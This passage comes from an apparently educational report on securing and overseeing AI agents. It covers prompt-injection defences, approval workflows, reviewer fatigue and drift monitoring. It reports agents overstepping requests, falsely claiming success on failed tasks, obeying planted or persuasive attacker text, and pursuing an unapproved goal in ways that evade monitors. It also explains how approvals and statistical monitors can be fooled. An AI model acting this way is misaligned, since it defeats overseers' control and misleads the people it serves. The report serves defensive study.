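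Newer models still complete fewer tasks when they must follow a fixed plan. Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, completed 72% of AgentDyn's tasks with no defence and no attack, and none with CaMeL. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the model's success rate from 90% to 43%.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the apparent loss comes from an unequal comparison. Earlier studies compared protected agents, which had to finish without human help, with unprotected agents that nobody supervised. In practice, a careful company would have a person approve the unprotected agent's important actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that an agent could finish without needing approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24%, FIDES finished 50% and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59%. Prudentia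 shows the planning model which actions the rules will block, so the model can look for another way to finish the task.

Measuring security on current models is harder because the standard attacks have stopped working. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tried AgentDojo's own attack on several models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, in ten tasks with four attempts each. No model obeyed it, but the agents were also following the study's own safety rules. Some models did obey instructions the researchers had worded differently. A defence tested only against the old attack could therefore score perfectly even if it did nothing.

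In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2026) avoided this problem by asking what the rules would permit if an attacker fully controlled the model. They counted an attack as blocked only if no sequence of permitted actions could achieve its goal. Their system, Sapien, ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a test with longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with it as without it. These block rates are stronger evidence than a low success rate for one attack, because they do not depend on how the attacker words the message. The lower rates on Toolathlon also show how much remains exposed in long tasks, where the agent legitimately needs many tools.

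### Runtime assurance in aircraft and robots

If the enforcement point denies a refund, the money stays where it is, but an aircraft keeps moving after a command is denied, so denial alone is not enough. Engineers handle this with *runtime assurance*. A complex controller, which may use machine learning, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches it, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover.

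The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters repeatedly checks the aircraft's predicted path against a map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Let F(x, u) be every state the machine might reach by the next check if it is now in state x and carries out command u. The switching rule is:

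- if F(x, u) lies entirely within R, carry out u;
- otherwise, hand control to the simple controller.

A machine that starts in R stays in R. Any command the monitor accepts leads to another recoverable state, and the simple controller can keep the machine safe starting from any recoverable state. Engineers don't have to verify the complex controller, but they do have to calculate R and F correctly.

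Take a warehouse robot moving towards a wall at a constant 2 metres a second. It can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. It may keep going only if its distance from the wall is at least

2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.2 metres

To ensure that a car stops in time, a rule must allow for the distance the car travels before the next check plus its stopping distance. Both depend on speed, so a rule that ignores speed can't ensure this. One of the driving rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec made the car stop suddenly when an obstacle came within five metres, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop, even with hard braking.

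A digital agent often lacks all three parts of this arrangement. No equation predicts what will follow from an email, so nobody can calculate F. Irreversible actions, such as emailing bank details to a stranger, leave no recoverable state. There may also be no simple controller that can finish the job safely. Stopping the agent instead can also do harm, for example by leaving a batch of refunds half finished.

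A deployer can sometimes arrange for an action to be cancelled or undone. The bank could hold each refund for an hour before sending it, so that staff or software could cancel it. Database software can group changes into one transaction and undo them all if any step fails. These measures work within the deployer's own systems, but the deployer cannot undo what a customer does after reading a misleading email.

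### Payments that are harmless one at a time

Checking each action separately can let through a series of actions that is harmful as a whole. Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example can spend up to $200 on one purchase, and it misunderstands a request and places seven separate orders for $180 chairs. Every order is within the limit, but together they cost $1,260.

A rule that remembers history also keeps a running total. If S is the amount already spent this week and x is the next purchase, the rule allows the purchase only if

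x ≤ $200 and S + x ≤ $1,000

The first five chairs bring the total to $900. The sixth would bring it to $1,080, so the enforcement point denies it.

The total has to include payments that the system has approved but not yet made. If two $80 orders arrive together when the assistant has spent $900, each would pass on its own because it would bring the total to $980, but together they would bring it to $1,060, which is over the limit. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, reserves the money for actions that have passed review. *RATION* (2026) also checks cumulative limits before each call, but it updates its totals after the call has run. That is safe only if calls run one at a time or the software reserves their cost in some other way.

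A sequence of actions can be harmful even if an agent has permission to take each one. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company, which could leak the data. Their rule would take the earlier read into account when the agent asks to send the email. The same problem can involve two agents, such as an adviser that knows about a planned merger and a trader that must not know about it. The enforcement point can catch an improper exchange between them only if it keeps a history that covers both. Kaptein and colleagues offer this as a theoretical framework and report no test results.

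Sapien can describe a permitted sequence in more detail. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week, Sapien's rules can require the agent to read the transaction list first, and then allow it to pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount that person sent. A fixed rule could not specify the recipient in advance, and a general permission to send money would let an attacker choose one.

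### Identical actions with different purposes

A history of tool calls can't distinguish two actions that differ only in purpose. Suppose the bank's agent refunds $35 to one customer because the bank overcharged her, and refunds the same amount to a similar customer so that she will withdraw a complaint to the regulator. In both cases, the fee exists, the amount is within every limit and the agent has taken the same steps. The enforcement point applies the same function to identical inputs, so it either allows both refunds or denies both.

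The bank could add the purpose as another input, but the purpose, like the task description, would have to come from a record the agent cannot edit. Even then, the employee who wrote the record may have left out the real reason.

Harm can also depend on the meaning of a text. Suppose a manager asks the office assistant to summarise a contract for the finance director. The assistant reads the right document and emails the right person, but its summary leaves out a clause that renews the contract automatically unless the company cancels by 31 January. The company misses the deadline and pays for another year. A rule that checks the document, the recipient and the order of the steps would not detect the omission.

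In Sapien, a rule can include a narrow yes-or-no question for a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. This could catch the missing clause, and a narrow question is easier to answer than "is this action safe?" Tiffany and colleagues describe this check as a best-effort measure. The judging model can make the same mistake as the assistant, and it has to read text that an attacker may have written.

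Shi and colleagues exclude a related attack from Progent's scope. An attacker who sells chairs can write a product page that persuades the assistant to choose their chairs over better ones at the same price. The purchase uses only the permissions the task requires, so removing unnecessary permissions would not prevent the attack.

### Who may change the rules

An agent that receives new tasks needs rules that can change, but anyone who controls those changes can defeat the check. Progent handles this by treating stricter and looser rules differently. When its language model proposes new rules, a separate program looks for any action that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If A(P) is the set of actions that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules allow, the change takes effect automatically only when

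A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. An attacker who fools the rule-writing model therefore cannot gain a permission unnoticed, but might still get the rules tightened until the agent can no longer work. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

Progent's main results do not show how much this safeguard adds, because the researchers simulated a careless user by setting the system to approve every expansion automatically. Attacks succeeded less often when the system denied every expansion, and never succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. The next section examines how far a deployer can rely on such review.

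RATION loosens some of its rules without anyone's approval. When an agent exceeds a threshold for unusual activity, the software holds the action, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. This avoids constant interruptions, but a threshold of 20 calls would rise to about 152 after five interventions, so an agent that kept repeating the same mistake would be stopped less and less often. RATION does not loosen its explicit limits this way.

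The outcome also depends on which rule takes precedence when two conflict. AESP allows an action if any applicable rule permits it, so one broad rule can override several strict ones. AESP therefore requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions. Progent lets an organisation set permanent rules that task-specific rules cannot override. A bank could use these to keep its $50 limit in place, whatever rules a manager or a language model wrote for a new task.

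### When the rules lag behind a legitimate objective

Suppose a regulator orders the bank to refund a $75 charge to thousands of customers by the end of the month. The refund agent receives the new task, but the $50 limit is still in force. The enforcement point correctly applies a rule that no longer suits the work, so employees have to handle every case or the bank misses the deadline.

A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish its task. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. Progent's default reply to a blocked agent includes "Please try other tools or arguments", which helps the agent recover from a harmless mistake. But the same reply could prompt an agent prone to overstepping its authority to try the customer-service software instead of the payment system. A safer reply would state the limit and tell the agent to pass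 the case to an employee.

Rules learned from an agent's past behaviour are especially likely to lag behind changes in its tasks. *AgentGuardian* (2026) builds its rules from an agent's logs and permits only sequences of tool calls that fit the workflow it has learned. This saves people from writing the rules by hand. However, a legitimate new task may require a sequence that the agent has never used, and the system cannot tell such a sequence from an attack.

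The bank can use refusals to find rules that need attention. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, an attempt at an undefined action appears on a list, and a reviewer can then define the action and set rules for it. The system keeps one entry for each type of action so that a blocked agent that retries thousands of times doesn't fill the list. It stores parameter names but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

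The bank needs only a temporary change to comply with the regulator's order. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) proposes pre-approved exceptions that expire on a set date and leave a record. The bank could allow $75 refunds for this one charge until the end of the month and keep the $50 limit for everything else. It would also have to recalculate the daily limit, because $5,000 a day covers only 66 of these refunds.

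## Human approval and its limits

Instead of allowing or denying an action, an enforcement point can hold it and ask a person to decide. At the fictional bank, for example, an employee decides every refund above $50. The level of protection depends on what the employee can see and whether there is still time to prevent the harm.

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements, four of which are common. Each involves different information, delays and workload, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents.

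| Form of oversight | What the person sees | How long they have | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed action, often without the steps that led to it | As long as the action can wait | That action |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before the agent has read most of the material | As long as the task can wait | A bad approach, but not a wrong amount the agent enters later |
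| Supervising with power to interrupt | Actions as they happen, or a summary of them | Seconds for a refund, perhaps minutes for a long task | Later actions, and the present one if it is slow enough |
| Reviewing afterwards | The finished work and the logs | Hours or days | A repeat of the mistake, and any harm the organisation can still reverse |

According to the review, an approval request that arrives after an irreversible action is only a notification. The bank therefore has to hold an email to a customer until the employee answers the request.

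A reviewer may also be able to edit an action, not only accept or refuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can return control to the operator, who changes an action's details before it runs. A bank employee could then correct a refund from $75 to $57 without sending the case back.

### Choosing which actions need approval

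A deployer can decide which actions need human approval by asking how much harm each could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how far it differs from what the deployer has tested. At a bank, for example, a routine $30 refund needs no approval on any of these grounds. Sending a statement to a new address needs approval because nobody can recall it. Even a small first refund in a foreign currency needs approval because the bank has no test results for it.

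Novelty matters most for a system whose objective can change. But the new element may be an instruction, as it was with the marketing manager, while each action still looks ordinary. New standing instructions therefore need approval too.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) uses similar criteria in its governance framework for agents, which the government launched on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and atypical behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

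In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, turned such criteria into rules. It scored each type of IT request by how severe and how reversible a mistake would be, and by whether a person could realistically review each step.

- For 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair.
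- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

A company that asks whether human review is realistic avoids relying on approvals that nobody can give properly. However, Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, even though revoking access does not take back data that someone has already read. The case study reports the money saved but no error rates.

Reviewers also need written criteria, because "risky" means different things to different people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three AI personas labelled 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic persona called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan designed the personas to differ, so the gap does not measure disagreement among real employees, but it shows how much a reviewer's attitude to risk can change the labels.

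### Accountability under Singapore's framework

IMDA divides responsibility for an agent within an organisation. Senior leaders set its permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor it, and cybersecurity teams define its baseline protections. Users follow the organisation's policies and report faults. Contracts should specify outside suppliers' responsibilities. In a case study from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, specialists review each report that an agent drafts, but a named owner remains accountable for how the firm uses the system. The bank could similarly hold its head of payment operations accountable for refunds that other employees approve.

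IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, and a high-risk decision can require a written justification. Where possible, the system should enforce the approval requirement instead of relying on the agent to follow its instructions. If no supervisor is reachable, the system should deny the action.

IMDA suggests checking that oversight still works by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without reading it, or that the agent is usually right. The bank could find out which by placing known bad refunds in the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The results could also be used as evidence in the assessment of human oversight under NIST's Map 3.5.

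### Approval workload as volume grows

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day. Software sends 5% of them for approval, and each takes two minutes to review:

2,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 200 minutes

One employee can do this in three hours and 20 minutes. If the volume rises tenfold, the same rule produces 1,000 requests and 2,000 minutes of work, or more than 33 hours a day. A reviewer who can spend 400 minutes a day on approvals would need four colleagues. If the company hires nobody, something else has to give way:

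- *Time per request.* The reviewer gets through all 1,000 requests by spending 24 seconds on each.
- *Speed.* The reviewer keeps to two minutes and handles 200 requests, so the backlog grows by 800 a day. After five days, 4,000 requests are waiting, which is 20 days' work.
- *Coverage.* The company sends only 1% of actions for approval. The reviewer can handle these 200 requests properly, but 800 actions a day that would have needed approval now go ahead without it.

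Shorter reviews are probably the most likely outcome, because they require no decision and the records still look complete. By contrast, managers will notice a backlog, and someone has to decide to reduce coverage.

Turan simulated a reviewer who tires. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 50 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action for review, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from measurements of real people.

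In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker deliberately created the fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones. Even without an attacker, people can learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask too often. NIST compares that habit to approving a login prompt after criminals have sent one after another to a person's phone.

### How accurately people review agents' work

Concern about this problem long predates AI agents. In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails. Later research found that people monitor reliable automation less closely (complacency) and tend to accept automated suggestions even when these are wrong (automation bias). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to present-day systems.

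Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the largest recent test. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for permission as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

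An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also sells the agent, and it published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check. But the setting alone does not easily explain the low detection rate, and the rate's fall during long sessions fits the earlier research on complacency.

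People also miss mistakes in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers use a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard.

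Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether programmers fixed the fault than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not.

A visible failure made programmers more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came immediately after an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

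Setting permission rules in advance did not help people stop more overreach by an AI assistant in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action blocked about 60% of these, compared with about 40% for people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

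The rules did little because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, and then usually approved the actions when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately, so the comparison was not fully randomized, and no participant's own money was at stake.

Supervising an agent as it works has drawbacks too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks themselves and watched an agent do eight others, on sites designed to manipulate users. Watching narrowed their attention and took more mental effort, and they felt less in control.

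### Approval and interruption among experienced users

Outside the laboratory, people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code when its default setting still required them to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

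More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

More interruptions may mean better oversight, but they may also mean that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's study doesn't show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed. Nearly all the sessions involved programming, where people can test the result.

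The agent also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when an agent recognises that it is unsure, but one that has confidently accepted an attacker's goal may not ask.

### Whether approval provides accountability

Supporters of approval argue that an agent cannot answer for what it does, so a person should decide before it takes a serious action. The approval records who made the decision, so a customer harmed by it knows whom to challenge. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks for high-risk AI often require people to keep meaningful control and make the final decision.

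Critics reply that routine approval becomes a formality. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Fisher and Galluzzo, in their NIST post, say that habitual approval undermines the accountability it is supposed to provide. Mitchell and colleagues add that extended use of AI weakens the critical skills overseers need. They want better support for reviewers, such as training, rotation and deliberate pauses, rather than less oversight.

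The experiments support the critics on frequent, routine requests. A record that someone clicked "approve" after 24 seconds does not show that they judged the request, and it can shift blame to an employee who had no real chance of finding the mistake. But none of these experiments tested a specialist who receives a few important requests a day and has enough time and information to investigate each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

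A person can also be accountable for a system's actions without approving each one. The head of payment operations can answer for the $50 limit, the tests that support it and the losses on refunds below it without seeing each refund. Approval is most useful in the few cases where the reviewer might reasonably say no.

### Approving a plan

Reviewing a plan lets a person make one decision instead of dozens, and people seem to take that decision more seriously. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but 3% of its requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's August figures. However, a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate is not evidence that people catch dangerous plans.

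*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with everyday tasks, warns that plausible plans can mislead users and that participants may have overlooked convincing but wrong steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent later did, and checked the plan instead of the code. Plan approval therefore needs an enforcement point that compares the agent's actions with the plan.

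Even that comparison fails if the objective changes partway through. Suppose a bank employee approves a plan to refund a $35 fee to 40 customers charged during an app failure. An AI agent will work through a list, confirm each charge, pay the refund and write to the customer. After the agent starts, the bank discovers that the failure ended at noon, so only 22 of the customers qualify. A manager tells the agent to refund only those 22.

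The approved list is now wrong. If the agent keeps following it, the bank could pay $630 to 18 people who do not qualify. Every payment would match the approved plan, so the enforcement point would allow it.

To prevent this, the bank can record the objective and its main assumptions with the plan. In this case, it would record the assumption that the failure lasted all day. Software can then suspend the approval when someone changes the instruction or corrects an assumption. The employee needs to see what the agent has already done, what remains and what has changed, because the important change would be easy to miss in a complete new plan.

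Users sometimes change their requirements during a task, which accounted for 5% of the interruptions in Anthropic's February study. The user's new instruction can trigger a fresh approval, but a new subgoal or a planted instruction gives the software no such signal.

For long tasks, the bank can therefore approve the plan one stage at a time. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of the 21 experienced coding-agent users surveyed preferred check-ins at key milestones. The bank might review the refunds after the first five customers, when a wrong list would have cost it at most $175.

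## Monitoring a system in operation

Approvals and milestone checks let a person see an agent's work at a few moments. Monitoring covers the time in between and can reveal patterns that no single approval would, such as a slow rise in refunds. The bank has to record what its agent does, establish what normal operation looks like, detect departures from it, and alert someone who can act. Software can also restrict the agent while that person investigates. Monitoring often finds a problem only after some harm has occurred, unlike a check that blocks an action beforehand.

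### What to record

A useful log lets a reviewer compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. The table shows one entry for the refund agent.

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Version 14 of the standing instructions, and the customer's message | An edit to the goal that nobody approved |
| Stated objective | "Refund the late fee of 3 March, charged in error" | A mismatch between the agent's stated aim and its actions |
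| Tools called | Fee lookup, then refund, with the values passed to each | Steps the task did not need |
| Data touched | One customer's March transactions | Access to accounts unrelated to the case |
| Authority used | A token for one refund of up to $35, with no human approval | An action under the wrong person's authority |
| Outcome | The payment system confirms that it paid $35 | A refund that the agent reported but never made |

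The agent fills in the stated objective field itself, so the field shows what the agent reported, which may not be what it was pursuing. The outcome should come from the payment system, because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agents had claimed success in 3% of the failed runs on telecom tasks, but in 45% to 48% of the failed runs in some other areas.

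Simple arithmetic on the log can catch some of these false reports. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a check that recalculated each agent's stated total from the tool results it had received. This check caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the figure to 96%. The method works for tasks with a total to recalculate, such as refunds, but not for tasks like summarizing contracts.

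Dubey also found that a deployer can monitor an agent without seeing inside its model. One monitor used the agent's text, its tool calls and their results, response times, errors and the model's confidence in each word. Removing the confidence data did not change the monitor's performance on four sets of runs.

Records of one task are often stored in several places. If a case agent, a refund agent and an outside storage company each keep their own log, nobody can reconstruct a refund unless all three record the same case number.

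### NIST's report on monitoring deployed AI

In March 2026 NIST published its most detailed treatment of monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from government, industry and research. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples below apply these categories to the refund agent.

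| Category | What it covers | Refund agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refunds that match a mistaken fee |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Outages in the payment system |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and useful to people | Whether customers understand a refusal |
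| Security | Attacks and misuse | Emails that contain planted instructions |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the records meet banking rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups of customers receive fewer refunds |

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which are neglected areas, from barriers, which are known obstacles. The gaps include a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, poor sharing of information about incidents, and little agreement on how to set baselines and the thresholds for acting on departures from them. The barriers include the difficulty of detecting drift, logs scattered across many systems, the cost of monitoring, and a shortage of qualified staff. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable.

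In the report, Rao and colleagues surveyed problems but did not test any monitoring method. The number of comments on a topic does not measure how much harm it causes. When a system's objective changes, people may disagree about what the system is intended to do, which weakens functionality monitoring just as it weakens Manage 2.4 in NIST's framework.

### Building a baseline

A baseline describes how the system behaves when it works properly. The bank could build one from several weeks of refunds that employees have checked, recording the mix of fees, the daily total, the tools used and the share of cases passed to employees.

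If the agent already had a fault during those weeks, the baseline will include that fault as normal behavior. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem in long conversations, where performance began to decline at the first turn, before any reference period could start. The bank should therefore include only verified refunds in the baseline.

A baseline can also stop applying after a model update. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and used it on another doing matched tasks. It raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed and healthy runs little better than chance, scoring 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dubey recalibrated it on the new model, the score rose to 0.885. The bank should therefore record the model and instruction versions each baseline was built on, and rebuild the baseline when either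 changes. Until enough new data has accumulated, employees can check a larger share of the refunds.

### A shift between two distributions

The *population stability index* (PSI) measures how far the mix of cases has moved from the baseline. Lenders have long used it to check whether their borrowers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. If qⱼ is the share of cases in category j at baseline and pⱼ is the share now, then

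PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

Suppose late fees made up 50% of the refund agent's cases at baseline, overdraft fees 30% and foreign transaction fees 20%. This month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

PSI = (−0.1 × ln 0.8) + 0 + (0.1 × ln 1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index under 0.10 means little change, and one of 0.25 or more warrants action. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these thresholds ignore sample size. A better test multiplies the index by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With three categories, if nothing has changed, the result exceeds 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

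With 100 cases in each period, the result is 3.1, so the shift could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 cases in each, it is 31.4, and the shift is almost certainly real. Under the rule of thumb, both count as "little change". A real shift can still be harmless, such as when more customers travel abroad in August.

The formula also fails when a category is empty in one of the periods, because it then requires dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. This matters for a changing agent because the bank wants to notice new kinds of requests. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids this problem. The bank could also set an alert for any category that was absent from the baseline.

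### Gradual change

Small changes can persist for weeks without any one day looking unusual. The *cumulative sum test* (CUSUM) adds them up. Let zₜ be the number of standard deviations by which day t's refunds exceed the normal average. The running sum starts at zero, and

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

An alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a chosen limit, h. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. The statistics package JMP sets k by default to half the shift the user wants to detect.

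Suppose refunds average $3,000 a day with a standard deviation of $400, and a fault raises them to $3,400. Then zₜ is 1 each day. With k = 0.5, the sum grows by 0.5 a day and passes a limit of h = 4 on the ninth day. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average, or $4,200, would not go off. Real totals vary from day to day, so the CUSUM alarm could come somewhat earlier or later.

By the ninth day, the agent has paid an extra $3,600. If all of that was mistaken, the loss exceeds the bank's monthly tolerance of $2,500. A limit of h = 2.5 would raise the alarm on the sixth day, after $2,400 in extra payments, but it would also cause more false alarms. If normal days vary independently and follow a bell curve, there would be a false alarm about once every 70 days instead of once every 340.

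Language models can violate the assumptions behind these calculations. According to *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026), classic methods need a known or simple starting distribution, which is impractical for free text. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* developed a CUSUM rule on one model and applied it unchanged to two others. The rule detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations on one and 1 of 18 on the other, partly because the design prevented an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34.

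### Ordinary-looking actions towards the wrong goal

If the agent had responded to the marketing manager's instruction by paying out $5,000 every day, CUSUM would have helped. A daily total of $5,000 is five standard deviations above the average, so the sum would have reached 4.5 on the first day. The hourly alert described earlier would have missed these payments.

But suppose the agent keeps issuing about 120 refunds a day, worth $25 each, for the same mix of fees. It simply chooses customers who might leave instead of customers the bank overcharged. The PSI stays near zero, and so does the cumulative sum. Let X be everything the monitor measures, G the approved goal and G′ the goal the agent is following. If

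P(X | G′) = P(X | G)

then any test based on X raises alarms equally often under both goals. A better formula cannot fix this. The bank has to measure something that differs between the goals, such as whether each refunded fee was a mistake.

Legitimate changes can cause false alarms. If a regulator orders the bank to refund thousands of $75 charges, both tests will probably raise an alarm even though the agent is doing what the bank wants.

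Dubey's results fit this pattern. On real agents with deliberately introduced faults that changed their visible behaviour, the main monitor caught 66% to 86% of goal drift in four of the five sets of runs that contained it. In a collection of unsafe runs built by other researchers, the monitor detected 51% of those in which an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

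### Comparing actions with the assigned objective

The most direct comparison is against a list of what the task permits. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines, for each task, a set of things that the agent may modify. An action is in scope if everything it names belongs to that set. For one refund, the set might contain only the late fee of 3 March.

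*OverAct* (2026) similarly compares the tools an agent calls with the tools the user's request requires. When a user asks a banking agent to "check my balance", the agent needs only the balance tool, so retrieving past transactions would count as excess. Software can make this comparison without a language model. However, the list of required tools follows the literal words of the request, and some users would welcome the extra information.

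As with least privilege, such lists are hard to write for open-ended work. *ScopeJudge* (2026) argues that a fixed policy cannot define the scope of a request it was not written for, so a monitor has to infer the scope from the user's request. Many deployers therefore use another language model as a judge. In one rubric, from *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), the judge scores whether an agent called the tools it needed and no others, used permitted values, and did not repeat calls needlessly.

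The refund agent would get full marks on that rubric even while it used refunds to reward customers for staying. The rubric needs a question about purpose, such as "Does the fee schedule show that the bank charged this fee by mistake?" The judge must also assess refunds against the objective that the bank approved. If it uses the marketing manager's new sentence as the objective, it will rate the refunds as compliant.

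A judge's miss rate is the share of bad actions it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of good actions it flags. The most informative figures for real work come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's check blocks actions before they happen, but it makes the same comparison that a monitor would. A fast filter that leans towards blocking runs first, and a slower review then examines whatever the filter flags.

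| Method | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's filter and slower review | 17% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, tested by Dubey | 45% | 5.2% |
| Dubey's statistical monitor | 46% | 17% |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the tests differed. Anthropic measured misses on only 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, and false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. In most of the misses it examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, because a plausible excuse could sway it.

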